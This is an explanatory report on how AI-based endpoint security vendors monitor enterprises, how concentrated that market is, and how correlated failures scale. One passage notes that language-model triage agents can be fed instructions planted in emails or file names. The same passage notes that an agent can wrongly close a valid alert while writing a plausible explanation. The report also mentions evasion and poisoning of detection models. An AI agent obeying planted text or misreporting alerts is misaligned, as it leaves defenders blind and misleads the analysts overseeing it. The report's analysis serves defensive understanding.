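# The risk of relying on a few AI-based security vendors to monitor most enterprises

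## How a security vendor monitors an enterprise and where AI enters

Many of the companies, hospitals and government offices that run thousands of laptops and servers pay a security vendor to detect and stop attacks on them. The customer installs the vendor's program, called a sensor, on each machine, or endpoint. The sensor records activity, blocks some of it, and sends a stream of records, called telemetry, to the vendor's cloud, where software and staff look for signs of an attack.

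CrowdStrike, which sells Falcon, and Microsoft, which sells Defender, publish enough about their systems to show how a vendor monitors an enterprise. Both now use AI for several tasks, including scoring files, investigating alerts and cutting machines off the network. Each also uses the same rules, models and servers for many enterprises. This may cause failures to affect many enterprises at once, whereas separate systems would have failed at different times and in different ways.

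### From the laptop to the cloud and back

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment. The attachment starts mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows tool for running scripts, and mshta.exe downloads a second program from a web address that nobody in the company has visited before.

The operating system notifies the sensor of these steps as they happen. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the Falcon sensor filters the records, keeps them in a local store that links related events, and compares that history with live activity. The history matters because the suspicious part is the sequence of steps. A check of mshta.exe alone would find nothing wrong, since Microsoft wrote and signed that file.

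The laptop can evaluate the event on its own. Its sensor holds detection content, a set of rules and settings that the vendor updates often and that define what the sensor looks for. A rule might flag mshta.exe whenever the command that starts it contains a web address. The sensor also holds classifiers, trained models that compute a score from the measurable features of a file or a run of behaviour. Microsoft lists small models for PDFs, Office macros, PowerShell scripts and other file types that attackers often abuse, and these return a verdict within milliseconds. Rules and classifiers are both detectors, meaning anything that determines whether an event is malicious.

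If Microsoft's sensor can't classify a file on the laptop, it sends a description of the file to the cloud, which often returns an answer within milliseconds. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) explains that the larger models run in the cloud because they need more memory, disk space and computing power than a vendor can reasonably use on a customer's laptop. They also use information Microsoft has gathered about the file elsewhere in the world. This wider information is an advantage of a large vendor, but the cloud is also where one customer's verdict starts to depend on the same systems as every other customer's.

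Security software acts on a model's score only when the score crosses a threshold set by the vendor. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a user in St Petersburg who downloaded new ransomware disguised as a Flash update. Several cloud models scored the file as suspicious, but the probability was too low to block it. The cloud service therefore had the laptop lock the file, upload it and wait a few seconds while heavier models examined the contents. With a lower blocking threshold, the first models would have stopped the file immediately, but they would also have stopped more harmless files.

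Suspicious behaviour that survives all this becomes an alert in the queue of the customer's security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. Until recently a person read each alert. Now a language-model agent may read it first. This is a program in which a language model reads the alert, then chooses further records to fetch and read until it reaches a verdict. Microsoft's triage agent closes the alerts it judges false and leaves those it judges real open for an analyst, with a written explanation. At present it handles emails that users report as suspect and, in preview, some cloud and identity alerts, so if the customer in this example used Defender, the laptop's alert might still wait for a person. CrowdStrike's equivalent, Charlotte AI, does sort alerts from endpoints such as laptops. According to CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI*, the agent produces a verdict, a confidence score,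 a recommendation and its reasons, and agrees with the company's own expert analysts more than 98% of the time.

That last figure is weaker than it looks because it measures agreement with CrowdStrike's analysts. CrowdStrike (2025) developed the agent closely with that same team and trained it on millions of triage decisions. If the analysts have a blind spot, the agent may well learn it, and the comparison won't reveal it. Agreement can also be high simply because real attacks are rare. If one alert in a hundred were a real attack, an agent that closed every alert unread would agree with perfect analysts 99% of the time.

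The final step is to isolate the laptop, which means cutting its network connections. A person can do this from a console, and in Defender the machine keeps its link to Microsoft's service so that monitoring continues. Software can also do it alone. Microsoft gives the timings for an attack through mshta.exe at QNET, a direct-selling company:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines flag the activity |
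| 09:25:02 | Software links the alerts and chooses isolation |
| 09:25:16 | Isolation begins |
| 09:25:28 | The laptop is off the network |

Nobody at QNET had to act in those 128 seconds. Microsoft limits this automatic isolation to workstations and to a fixed period, and staff can release the machine sooner. Microsoft says it holds the decision to 99% precision, meaning that about one isolation in a hundred hits a machine that was not under attack. Precision does not measure how many attacks the system failed to detect. CrowdStrike is more cautious by default. Its agents recommend actions, and a customer must choose which ones run without approval.

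Vendors automate because intruders move quickly. Veiga (2026), in *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity*, cites CrowdStrike's finding that intruders take 29 minutes on average to move from their first foothold to another target, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. A team that reads alerts by hand could perhaps keep up with the average intruder, but even Microsoft's 128 seconds would be too slow for the fastest one.

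### Why the sensor has such deep access

Most programs run in user mode, where the operating system restricts what each can touch. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has no such restrictions, and sensors on Windows commonly run part of their code there as drivers. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why. A kernel driver can observe every program that starts and every file that changes on the machine. It can load early in the boot sequence, ahead of malware that tries to start before the defences do. It is also harder to switch off, even for an attacker with administrator rights.

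The same position allows the sensor to intervene. CrowdStrike's driver can stop a malicious program from starting or a malicious file from reaching the disk, and Sophos, another vendor, also cites the ability to prevent activity before it occurs. The vendor can also collect extensive data. Macnica (2025), a Japanese supplier of CrowdStrike's product, announced a sensor version that can automatically copy a suspicious program's working memory and send it to the cloud, if the customer's administrator allows it. Working memory can contain passwords and open documents.

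An illegal memory access by code in the kernel brings down the whole machine, whereas Windows responds to the same mistake in an ordinary program by closing only that program, which the user can then restart. Microsoft therefore advises vendors to keep only a minimal sensor in the kernel, for collecting data and enforcing decisions, and to do the rest in user mode, including reading new detection content. Microsoft's *What's next* announced on 17 November 2026 that a Windows 11 platform built for this purpose was generally available. Microsoft says the platform reduces reliance on the kernel, but does not claim that it ends it.

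Moving a security sensor's code out of the kernel makes crashes less likely, but it does much less to prevent the harm done when a working sensor acts on a wrong verdict and isolates a healthy machine from the network. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* describes a case in which the isolated machine also loses its link to Microsoft's cloud, so the console can no longer release it. An administrator then has to download a script, transfer it to the machine and run it there.

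### What the vendor changes, and how often

Sensor code changes least often. *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates* (2025), a help page by IT staff at Mount Holyoke, an American college, reports about ten Falcon releases a year. Customers may stay one or two versions behind, and Mount Holyoke's default is one. They can't fall much further behind, because CrowdStrike expects sensors covered by its breach warranty to be no more than two versions old. Microsoft updates Defender's engine and platform monthly.

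Detection content changes far faster. CrowdStrike updates it several times a day as its researchers discover new methods of attack, according to *Technical Details* (2024). The files contain configuration data and no program code, so the vendor can send them without a new sensor release, but they still determine what code in the kernel does next. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published after a faulty content file crashed Windows machines that July, CrowdStrike stressed that the content was separate from the sensor's AI. The distinction matters because a vendor can fail all its customers at once even when no AI is involved.

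How quickly an updated model reaches customers depends on where it runs. As of 2024, CrowdStrike shipped its on-sensor models inside sensor releases, so a customer who delayed a sensor update also delayed the model. A vendor can replace a model in its own cloud for all customers in one step, and they can't delay the change because they have nothing to install.

### Two generations of AI

The classifiers are an older, narrow form of AI. A file classifier takes a list of numbers describing a file, such as its size, the randomness of its contents and its number of sections, and returns a score. The same version of the model will normally give the same file the same score on every customer's machine. This consistency makes the classifier easy to test, but it also means that an attacker who alters a malicious file until its score falls below the threshold can expect it to evade the classifier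 on other customers' machines.

Language-model agents are newer than classifiers and do a much wider range of work. One Microsoft agent runs multi-step investigations over as much as 100 megabytes of security data. At any step, such an agent can fetch the wrong records or misread the right ones, and two runs on the same alert may differ. The agent also reads text that attackers can write, such as emails, file names and commands, so they can try to plant instructions in it. A classifier's mistake usually lets through or blocks one file, but an agent can mistakenly close an alert that a detector had correctly raised and leave a plausible explanation of why nothing was wrong.

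Agents may be less uniform than classifiers in one respect. Microsoft's customers can correct its agent's verdicts on emails and save the corrections as lessons for later cases, so two companies' agents may slowly diverge. It is unclear how far they diverge in practice.

### Errors, and errors that coincide

Any detector can make two kinds of error. It misses an attack if it passes the employee's attachment as ordinary, and it raises a false alarm if it blocks the payroll program on payday because a new version looks odd. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error makes the other more common.

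A monoculture is a population of systems that share a component and so share its weaknesses, such as a thousand companies whose laptops all run the same version of the same sensor. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose two hospitals have detectors that each miss one new attack in a hundred. If the misses are independent, a new attack gets past both detectors one time in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.01). If both hospitals run the same model with the same settings, any attack that gets past one gets past the other, so both miss it one time in a hundred. Each hospital's own miss rate is the same in either case, but a joint miss is a hundred times more likely in the second.

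Real customers fall between these extremes because they run different sensor versions and choose different blocking policies. A monoculture makes correlated failure likely but not certain.

Customers of one vendor can share several things. The most obvious is the update channel, which carries each new file to all of their sensors. They also share the vendor's own systems, including its servers, software build tools and staff accounts. An attacker who gains control of these systems can use them to reach the customers, which is known as vendor compromise. The customers also share a detection model, which is open to evasion, meaning that an attacker makes malicious activity look harmless to a detector that is working as intended. Flaws in the model's training data affect everyone who uses the model, and deliberately corrupting that data is known as poisoning.

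The last is the outside AI supplier. Many companies build products on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few AI developers sell, and CrowdStrike lets customers build security agents on a model of their choice. The supplier's decisions then affect the customer's defences. *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, complained in September 2026 that general-purpose models refuse some of the work defenders need. CrowdStrike's answer is SafeMind, a set of security models it made with Nvidia. Kurtz was selling a product, but the dependence he described is real, and enterprises that buy from rival vendors may still rely on the same foundation model.

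## How concentrated enterprise monitoring is and why buyers converge

No single security vendor monitors most enterprises. Microsoft, the largest, took 28.6% of worldwide revenue from protecting PCs, laptops and phones in 2024, and CrowdStrike was probably second. Together they probably take between 40% and 50% of that revenue. A failure at either would leave most enterprises unaffected, but it could still hit thousands on the same day.

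### What the market shares show

The most often quoted market-share estimates come from two research firms, IDC and Gartner. *Worldwide Corporate Endpoint Security Market Shares, 2022* (Suby, 2023) gives IDC's figures for each vendor. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *It's Not Just CrowdStrike* (2024), reported from IDC's data that three companies held half the market in 2023. Microsoft published its own IDC share for 2023 (Microsoft, 2024) and again for 2024, but left out its rivals' shares.

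| Year | Microsoft | CrowdStrike | Top three vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14.8% | 14.9% | 38.5% |
| 2022 | 22.4% | 17.8% | 46.9% |
| 2023 | 25.8% | not given | about half |
| 2024 | 28.6% | not given | not given |

Below the two leaders, the market is split among many vendors. Trellix was third in 2022 with 6.7%, and another sixteen vendors had 1% or more. Server protection is even more fragmented. Suby counted most of it separately, and Trend Micro led that category with 15.1%, while CrowdStrike had 5.4%.

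Gartner's figures show less change than IDC's. Gartner (2025) gave Microsoft and CrowdStrike a combined 40% of a $15.7 billion market in 2024. Its 2026 estimate was still 40%, of an $18 billion market, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market. Who are they?* (2026). Gartner and IDC may define the market differently, and because 40% is a round figure, it could hide a few percentage points of growth. ResearchAndMarkets' *Endpoint Security Industry Global Report 2024-2025 and 2028* (2025) gives the top five vendors 55.1% of endpoint revenue in 2024, slightly less than the 56.6% that Suby's top five had two years earlier. Microsoft clearly gained market share after 2021, but it is uncertain whether the market as a whole has kept concentrating.

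Economists often reduce such a list to one number, the Herfindahl index, by squaring each vendor's percentage share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal vendors score 1,000. Suby's table gives about 700 for 2021. For 2022 the sum is

22.4² + 17.8² + 6.7² + … ≈ 990 to 1,000,

with a small range because he groups the smallest vendors together. Microsoft and CrowdStrike account for 819 of those points.

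The published shares allow only an estimate of the index for 2024. Microsoft's 28.6% contributes 818 points. If CrowdStrike had between 15% and 22%, and the smaller vendors added about 150 points, slightly less than in 2022, the index was between 1,200 and 1,450. Gartner's combined share of 40% for Microsoft and CrowdStrike implies a lower index, around 1,000. The merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so endpoint security is below that threshold on either estimate.

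Antitrust agencies use the index to judge whether firms could raise prices. It is also relevant to shared failures because, divided by 10,000, it is the chance that two randomly chosen dollars of spending went to the same vendor. That chance was about 7% in 2021 and is now somewhere between 10% and 15%.

### Fifteen companies and 62%

The Financial Times passage contained a more alarming figure, that 15 companies hold 62% of the market in cyber security products and services. It credited SecurityScorecard, which rates the security of other companies, but SecurityScorecard measured something other than share of the cyber security market.

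SecurityScorecard's *Redefining Resilience* (2024) examined the external attack surface, meaning the systems outsiders can detect from the internet. The study covered about 12 million organisations, according to SecurityScorecard's *Adversaries exploit third-party vulnerabilities* (2024), and counted technology products and services of every kind. Fifteen suppliers accounted for 62% of the products and services detected, and 150 suppliers for 90%.

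A count like this includes file-transfer programs, mail servers and remote-access gateways. It is a poor measure of who protects laptops, because a sensor on a laptop behind a company's firewall is usually invisible from outside. The 62% figure is evidence that enterprises share a lot of technology, but not that 15 security vendors dominate their market.

### Revenue, machines and critical firms

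Revenue shares are the easiest figures to obtain, but bundles distort them. In January 2022 Microsoft added a basic version of Defender for Endpoint at no extra charge to Microsoft 365 E3, a subscription that many companies already had for their office software. A company can have that licence and still run CrowdStrike's sensor. Staffed monitoring also distorts the shares, because Suby counts it as endpoint revenue when the vendor packages it with the software. A vendor whose analysts watch the customer's alerts therefore earns more endpoint revenue from each laptop.

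Each vendor's share of machines would better show how many computers could crash or lose protection together. Gartner gives only a minimum count, requiring vendors in its 2025 report to protect more than 7.5 million endpoints.

Even an exact count of machines would be a poor guide to the damage a vendor's failure could cause. Shortly after CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, Roslyn Layton reported in the economics publication ProMarket that it had crashed 8.5 million Windows installations. That is only slightly more than Gartner's minimum for a single vendor. The damage was still large because of which firms had bought the sensor. Airlines grounded planes, hospitals lost access to patient records, and a cyber insurer put the losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion.

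A security vendor with relatively few customers can still be very important. Zscaler, a network-security company that CrowdStrike has agreed to buy, has roughly 10,000 customers. CrowdStrike says they include half of the Fortune 500.

IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) divides customers into seven size bands, from fewer than 100 protected endpoints to more than 10,000, and finds that vendors' shares vary between them. Mike Jude, a research director at IDC, concludes that the market "remains fragmented; no vendor dominates". This is fair for the world as a whole, but a vendor with a fifth of world revenue could have a far larger share among one country's airlines or hospitals.

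Endpoint market shares also don't measure how many enterprises let language-model agents judge their alerts. In a 2025 Gartner survey, 14% of respondents used generative or agentic AI to detect threats and respond to incidents. In June 2026, Gartner still considered adoption by security teams limited. The older classifiers are much more widespread because they come with the endpoint sensor.

### Why buyers end up with the same vendors

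Microsoft's bundling makes its sensor hard to refuse. A company that already pays for Microsoft 365 gets a security product with it, so a rival must persuade the company to pay for a second one. In March 2022 Microsoft extended this approach to small companies by adding a fuller product, Defender for Business, to a subscription for firms with up to 300 users. Suby estimates that Microsoft's revenue from endpoint security, including servers, rose that year from $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion, and he names these bundles among the main causes.

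CrowdStrike, which has no office software to sell alongside Falcon, sells extra functions called modules, many of which use the sensor the customer has already installed. A customer who adds a module can drop another vendor's product, along with its licence fee and the program it runs on every laptop. Between January 2021 and January 2023, the proportion of CrowdStrike's subscription customers with six or more modules rose from 24% to 39%, even as the total number of subscription customers more than doubled to 23,019.

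CrowdStrike's licensing scheme, Falcon Flex, makes it even easier to buy more of its products. Customers commit once to spending a sum, then add products under the same contract. *CrowdStrike’s post-Mythos surge* (Vellante, 2026) cites interviews in which buyers valued Flex for its lower complexity, faster deployment and better price per product. In November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. quoted Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, crediting the company's growth to customers who "consolidated on the Falcon platform through Falcon Flex".

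Staff shortages also push buyers toward fewer vendors. Staff have to learn the console, settings and alerts of every additional tool. Suby notes that a security team with fewer vendors can become more expert in the products it keeps. Gartner advises midsize organisations with limited resources to run a small, closely integrated set of products, even if another vendor sells a better version of one of them. Many of these organisations also pay the vendor's or a partner's analysts to investigate and contain attacks, which makes the vendor harder to replace.

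Vendors widen their range by buying other companies. Gartner counted 400 reported mergers of cybersecurity companies in 2025. That March, Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, which secures cloud systems, and in July Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, which controls access to powerful accounts. On 23 November 2026, CrowdStrike announced a larger deal, a $43.9 billion offer for Zscaler. CrowdStrike's software monitors what happens on a device, while Zscaler's controls what that device may connect to (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*). Regulators and Zscaler's shareholders have yet to approve the deal, which the companies expect to close between August 2027 and January 2028.

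A deal can make customers depend on one vendor for more without making the market look more concentrated. The Zscaler deal would barely change the Herfindahl index for endpoint security, because Zscaler mainly guards connections. But the more than 2,000 enterprises that buy from both Zscaler and CrowdStrike would go from two independent suppliers to one. CrowdStrike also plans to merge the device and network records and train its SafeMind models on them.

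This consolidation is still partial. Gartner estimated in 2025 that only 20% of organisations bought related detection and response products from their endpoint vendor. Some buyers outside the US also want suppliers that keep data under local control. Gartner marked CrowdStrike down in 2026 because it offers customers few hosting locations outside Germany and the US.

### Fear of Mythos as a reason to buy

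In 2026 companies gained a new reason to buy when Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, led boards to ask their security chiefs how exposed they were. In August CrowdStrike announced that it had added $333 million of annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) in one quarter, 51% more than it added in the same quarter a year earlier, bringing the total to $5.84 billion. Vellante argues that Mythos turned AI security from a distant concern into an immediate purchase, and that CrowdStrike gained because it already had a sensor on so many machines.

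CrowdStrike did better the following quarter, adding $419.2 million, up 58%, to reach $6.26 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

Vellante's explanation is plausible, but Mythos can't be the whole cause. In August, CrowdStrike reported its fourth straight quarter of accelerating growth, so the acceleration began in 2025, before Mythos caused alarm. CrowdStrike's total is growing at 27% a year in a market that Gartner thinks is growing at about 14%, which suggests that CrowdStrike is gaining share. But some of that growth comes from outside endpoint security, because the total also includes products for securing AI agents, cloud systems and user accounts.

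Vellante also warns customers that each product they move to Falcon gives its AI more data and more authority to act, which increases the harm a wrong decision could do.

### The case for concentration

The best argument for a large vendor is that it can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. Suppose an attacker tries the same new malware on 1,000 companies, one after another, and each vendor learns to recognise it after ten of its own customers have been hit. If one vendor protects all 1,000 companies, ten are hit. If ten vendors protect 100 companies each and share nothing, ten of each vendor's customers are hit, or 100 companies in total.

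Large vendors process an enormous amount of data. Microsoft says Defender draws on 84 trillion signals a day. CrowdStrike counts trillions of daily events from Falcon, and Zscaler processes more than 750 billion transactions a day.

But the example depends on some favourable assumptions. If vendors exchange malware samples, the ten smaller ones learn faster and the gap narrows. If the attacker strikes all 1,000 companies at once, nobody has time to learn from anyone else. The benefit also depends more on a vendor's absolute size than on its market share, so two or three vendors with tens of millions of machines each might spot a widespread attack almost as early as a monopolist. The argument for concentration is therefore much stronger when the alternative is fifty tiny vendors than when it is five large ones.

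A single vendor can also close gaps between tools. An intruder may steal a password from a laptop, use it to log in to a cloud service and then copy files out over the network. Three products from three vendors might each record one unremarkable event. Otto reports that CrowdStrike plans to put device activity beside network connections so that an analyst can follow the whole attack. Gartner also expects AI to be harder to use well in organisations whose security products come from many suppliers.

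Small firms may have the most to gain from relying on a large vendor. A company with 50 employees can't staff a team to read alerts at night, but it can subscribe to a product that a large vendor maintains for thousands of others. Without that vendor, it would probably have much weaker monitoring. A more varied market would do little for a firm that couldn't operate the products it bought.

Layton makes this case in response to Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who wrote after the July 2024 outage that "concentration can create fragile systems". Layton accepts that more people suffer when a widely used product fails, but replies that the same concentration protects them from attacks every day without anyone noticing. She argues that standard theories of competition assume firms compete for revenue and leave out foreign governments that try to steal from those firms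 or destroy their systems. Companies mostly have to defend themselves against these governments. Breaking up a large vendor would not remove the underlying faults, and breaches and glitches might become more frequent with more vendors.

The computer scientists Fred Schneider and Kenneth Birman, who studied software monocultures, observed that diversity multiplies the attacks that can compromise "some platform someplace in the system". A company that runs five kinds of software has five sets of flaws for an attacker to try, and one success may be enough to get in.

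This is a real drawback of diversity, because more vendors could increase the chance that at least one system is compromised. But they could also reduce the risk of many being compromised together, which is Khan's concern. Daniel Geer and colleagues warned of the same risk in 2003 when they criticised the dominance of Windows.

Layton reports that Schneider and Birman also favour a monoculture only when it is combined with automated diversity, which means automatically altering each copy of a program so that one attack won't work on all of them. The monoculture then lets defenders concentrate on getting the settings right, while the alterations limit attacks on flaws in the software itself. Layton extends this conclusion to a concentrated market. But having few vendors doesn't by itself produce those alterations, and a vendor that sends the same detection content to all its customers is doing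 the opposite.

Layton also expected the market to correct itself. CrowdStrike's shares lost a quarter of their value after the outage, and Delta Air Lines hired a lawyer to pursue $500 million in damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Two years later, CrowdStrike reported record sales. Customers may have judged that it had fixed the problem, as Layton predicted, or they may have found leaving too costly.

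### Whether larger vendors detect more

If shared telemetry improves detection, larger vendors should detect more attacks. CrowdStrike says it detected and blocked everything, with no false alarms, in a 2025 test by MITRE, an American non-profit that evaluates security products by imitating known attackers' methods. That result would be evidence for an advantage of size only if smaller vendors did worse under the same conditions.

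SecurityScorecard's ratings are weak evidence that large technology suppliers are no more secure than others. Only 2 of the 15 largest suppliers (13%) earned an A, compared with 63 of all 150 (42%). But the shares earning an A or B were similar, at 73% of the 15 and 77% of the 150, and the sample may include few security vendors.

Public tests could provide better evidence. Gartner's 2025 report covered only vendors that had entered at least two well-known tests in the previous two years, so results exist for vendors of different sizes. But large vendors could score well even if their extra telemetry added nothing, because good detection may have helped them grow. In an IDC survey of 1,015 North American organisations, the main reason for changing endpoint vendor was to block more attacks with fewer false alarms, so vendors with good detection will gain customers if buyers can recognise it.

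## Why shared failures cost more than separate ones

Suppose every security vendor, large or small, has the same chance of failing in a given year. Concentration then doesn't change how many enterprises fail on average, but it causes more of them to fail at once, which can make the same number of failures far more expensive.

### The same average, a wider spread

Split N firms equally among k vendors. In any year each vendor fails with probability p and takes all N/k of its customers down. The expected number of firms down is then

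k × p × N/k = Np

The number of vendors doesn't change the average number of firms that go down each year. If each vendor has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, an average of 20 out of 1,000 firms go down, whether they all share one vendor or are spread across fifty.

The spread around that average does depend on k. Each vendor's failure is a yes-or-no event with variance p(1−p). Adding up k vendors gives k of these variances, plus a covariance of ρp(1−p) for each of the k(k−1) ordered pairs of vendors. Here ρ is the correlation between two vendors' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Each vendor accounts for N/k firms, so multiplying the sum by (N/k)² gives the variance in the number of firms down:

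Variance = N²p(1−p) × [1 + (k−1)ρ] / k

Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far a year typically falls from the average. For 1,000 firms and p = 2%:

| Vendors | Correlation | Standard deviation | Chance that some vendor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 140 firms | 2% |
| 10 | 0 | 44 firms | 18% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 85 firms | about 13% |

Using ten independent vendors instead of one cuts the spread by two-thirds, but some vendor fails about every five or six years rather than every fifty. Most of those failures affect 100 firms each.

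The 13% figure depends on where the correlation comes from. It is based on the assumption that in 30% of years the ten vendors either all fail or all keep working, perhaps because they rely on the same supplier, and that in other years they fail independently. All 1,000 firms then go down together about once in 170 years. With a single vendor this would happen once in 50 years, and with ten independent vendors it would essentially never happen.

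Adding vendors helps less and less when their failures are correlated. At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation can't fall below 77 firms, no matter how many vendors there are. The 0.3 is an illustration, and measuring the actual correlation between detectors requires testing several of them on the same attacks.

Real vendors also differ in size, which the formula can account for if the Herfindahl index, divided by 10,000, replaces 1/k. Estimates of the index for endpoint security in 2024 range from 1,000 to 1,450, equivalent to between seven and ten vendors of equal size. At the upper estimate, the standard deviation is 53 firms if vendors fail independently and 89 if the correlation is 0.3. With that correlation, halving the index would reduce the standard deviation only from 89 to 83, so what vendors have in common may matter more than their market shares. These estimates are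 worldwide, however, and the hospitals of one region could be much closer to having a single vendor.

Endpoint security is far more varied than the desktop operating systems that started the debate about monocultures. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) borrows a measure from ecology that converts unequal market shares into an equivalent number of equally used products. In June 2013 Windows had 91.5% of desktops, and the market was equivalent to 1.39 products. Counting each version of Windows, Mac OS and Linux separately raised the figure to 3.97, but Hernandez-Castro and Rossman thought the lower one more realistic because versions share so much code. Counting rival security products separately can likewise overstate diversity when they are built on one foundation model.

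### When one large failure is worse than ten small ones

If each failed firm loses $1 million however many others fail, the expected loss is $20 million a year with any number of vendors. An insurer would still care how much losses vary from year to year, because it must be able to pay for the worst year. For society, one large failure is worse than the same number of separate failures only if each firm's loss grows when others are down too.

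When repair capacity is limited, a shared failure can cause more downtime than separate ones. Suppose crews can restore 100 firms a day. If a single vendor's failure takes down 1,000 firms, the last of them wait ten days and the average wait is 5.5 days, for a total of 5,500 firm-days of downtime. If ten vendors with 100 clients each fail at different times, crews restore each group within a day, and the total is 1,000 firm-days.

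Expected downtime is 110 firm-days a year with one vendor, 22 with ten small independent vendors, and 48 with ten small vendors whose failures have a correlation of 0.3. The independent vendors would each have to fail in 8% of years, four times as often as the single vendor, before expected downtime reached 110 firm-days. At a correlation of 0.3, each would have to fail a little over twice as often as the single vendor.

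These gains require crews that can help any vendor's customers. If each of ten small vendors relies on its own staff, and has a tenth as many staff as the large vendor, 100 firms still wait up to ten days. Expected downtime is then 110 firm-days, the same as with one large vendor.

Dependence between firms can make shared failures better or worse. Two hospitals in a city are partial substitutes, since ambulances can go to one if the other is down. Suppose each vendor fails in 2% of years and takes its customers down with it. If the hospitals share a vendor, both go down in 2% of years. If they use independent vendors, both go down in only 0.04% of years, although at least one goes down in about 4%.

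Flights stop if an airline, its airport or its fuel supplier fails. If each security vendor fails in 2% of years, flights stop in 2% of years when all three firms share a vendor, but in 5.9% when they use three independent vendors. Using different vendors is therefore most useful among firms that can replace one another, and can be harmful along a supply chain.

### How attackers respond to a popular product

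Accidents are no more likely because a product has many customers, but attacks may be. Suppose that developing an attack on one product costs c, and that each firm it opens is worth v to the attacker. With N firms split equally among k products, the attack pays when

v × N/k > c

If each of 1,000 firms is worth $10,000, the result depends heavily on the cost of an attack:

| Cost per product | One product | Ten products |
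|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Attack pays, all 1,000 firms hit | No attack pays, because each product yields $1 million |
| $50,000 | All 1,000 firms hit for $50,000 | All 1,000 firms hit for $500,000 |

Diversity can prevent expensive attacks altogether, but with cheap ones it only multiplies the attacker's costs, in this case reducing profit from $9.95 million to $9.5 million. Deterring the cheap attack would take more than 200 equal products. Even this may overstate the protection, because beating one product may make the next easier to beat.

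Diversity among vendors does little against an attacker who is targeting one particular firm. A spy agency that values a defence contractor's files at more than c will attack whichever security product the contractor uses.

In *Risks of Monoculture* (Communications of the ACM, 2004), Mark Stamp wrote that diseases find their victims at random, whereas computer attackers have more reason to attack a monoculture because the results are more spectacular. He therefore suggested that the case for diversity may be stronger in computing than in biology. He was writing after the Blaster worm had infected more than 1.4 million Windows machines in under a month. But he noted that diversity can't stop attacks on the standards that all products must share to communicate.

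AI is probably making many attacks cheaper. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws, which implies that the number they exploit has roughly doubled.

These figures cover all software and don't measure the cost of beating a security product. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first, although fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws had 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. If attacks keep getting cheaper, seven or ten substantial vendors will deter fewer of them.

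### The argument over Windows

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known case against a software monoculture in *CyberInsecurity*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had long opposed Microsoft's dominance, published the report but said Geer and his colleagues reached their conclusions independently. *CyberInsecurity* argues that an attack threatens a whole society either by hitting a unique and indispensable target, such as air traffic control, or by spreading uncontrollably from one machine to the next. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because nearly every computer had the same flaws.

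Spare computers don't help against an attack if they share the flaw it exploits. Geer and colleagues therefore distinguished redundancy, which protects against random faults, from diversity, which limits how far an attack can spread. A hospital with a backup server has redundancy, but if both servers run the same security sensor, a fault in the sensor can stop both.

A large security vendor is a unique target, and its systems connect directly to thousands of enterprises, so an attack can reach them without having to spread from one customer to the next. But societies may be able to protect unique targets by concentrating people and resources on them, so three vendors may be easier to guard well than thirty.

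"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in any critical industry or government, and said this "would moot monoculture risk". But by the variance formula, moving 1,000 firms from one vendor to two independent ones only reduces the standard deviation of the number of firms affected from 140 to 99, and one failure can still take down 500. The same limit would change nothing if applied to the worldwide endpoint security market, since even Microsoft has well under half of it. It would matter only in particular industries or countries.

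Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later criticised its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he objected that running two operating systems takes more money and expertise, and that one system configured by experts is far safer than two configured by less expert staff. He also thought the comparison with farming was misleading, because South American potatoes come in hundreds of varieties, whereas an organisation might manage two operating systems, and "two is little better than one". This last point is consistent with the formula if failures are correlated. At ρ = 0.3, adding a second vendor reduces the standard deviation only from 140 firms to 113.

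Bradner (2004) made a similar complaint. He accepted that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about 10% of its machines to one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three unrelated ones. Security buyers have more choice, so his objection is weaker for them. Schneier's point about expertise still applies, because a company that uses several vendors must configure each vendor's product correctly.

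The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider led a workshop on the risks, and Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported its advice to go ahead. The advice rested on dividing attacks into three kinds:

- Configuration attacks exploit bad settings. A monoculture helps against these, because experts can prepare one set of settings with great care.
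- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the program itself. A monoculture makes these worse.
- Trust attacks use one compromised machine to reach others that trust it. Diversity can make these easier by giving the attacker more ways in.

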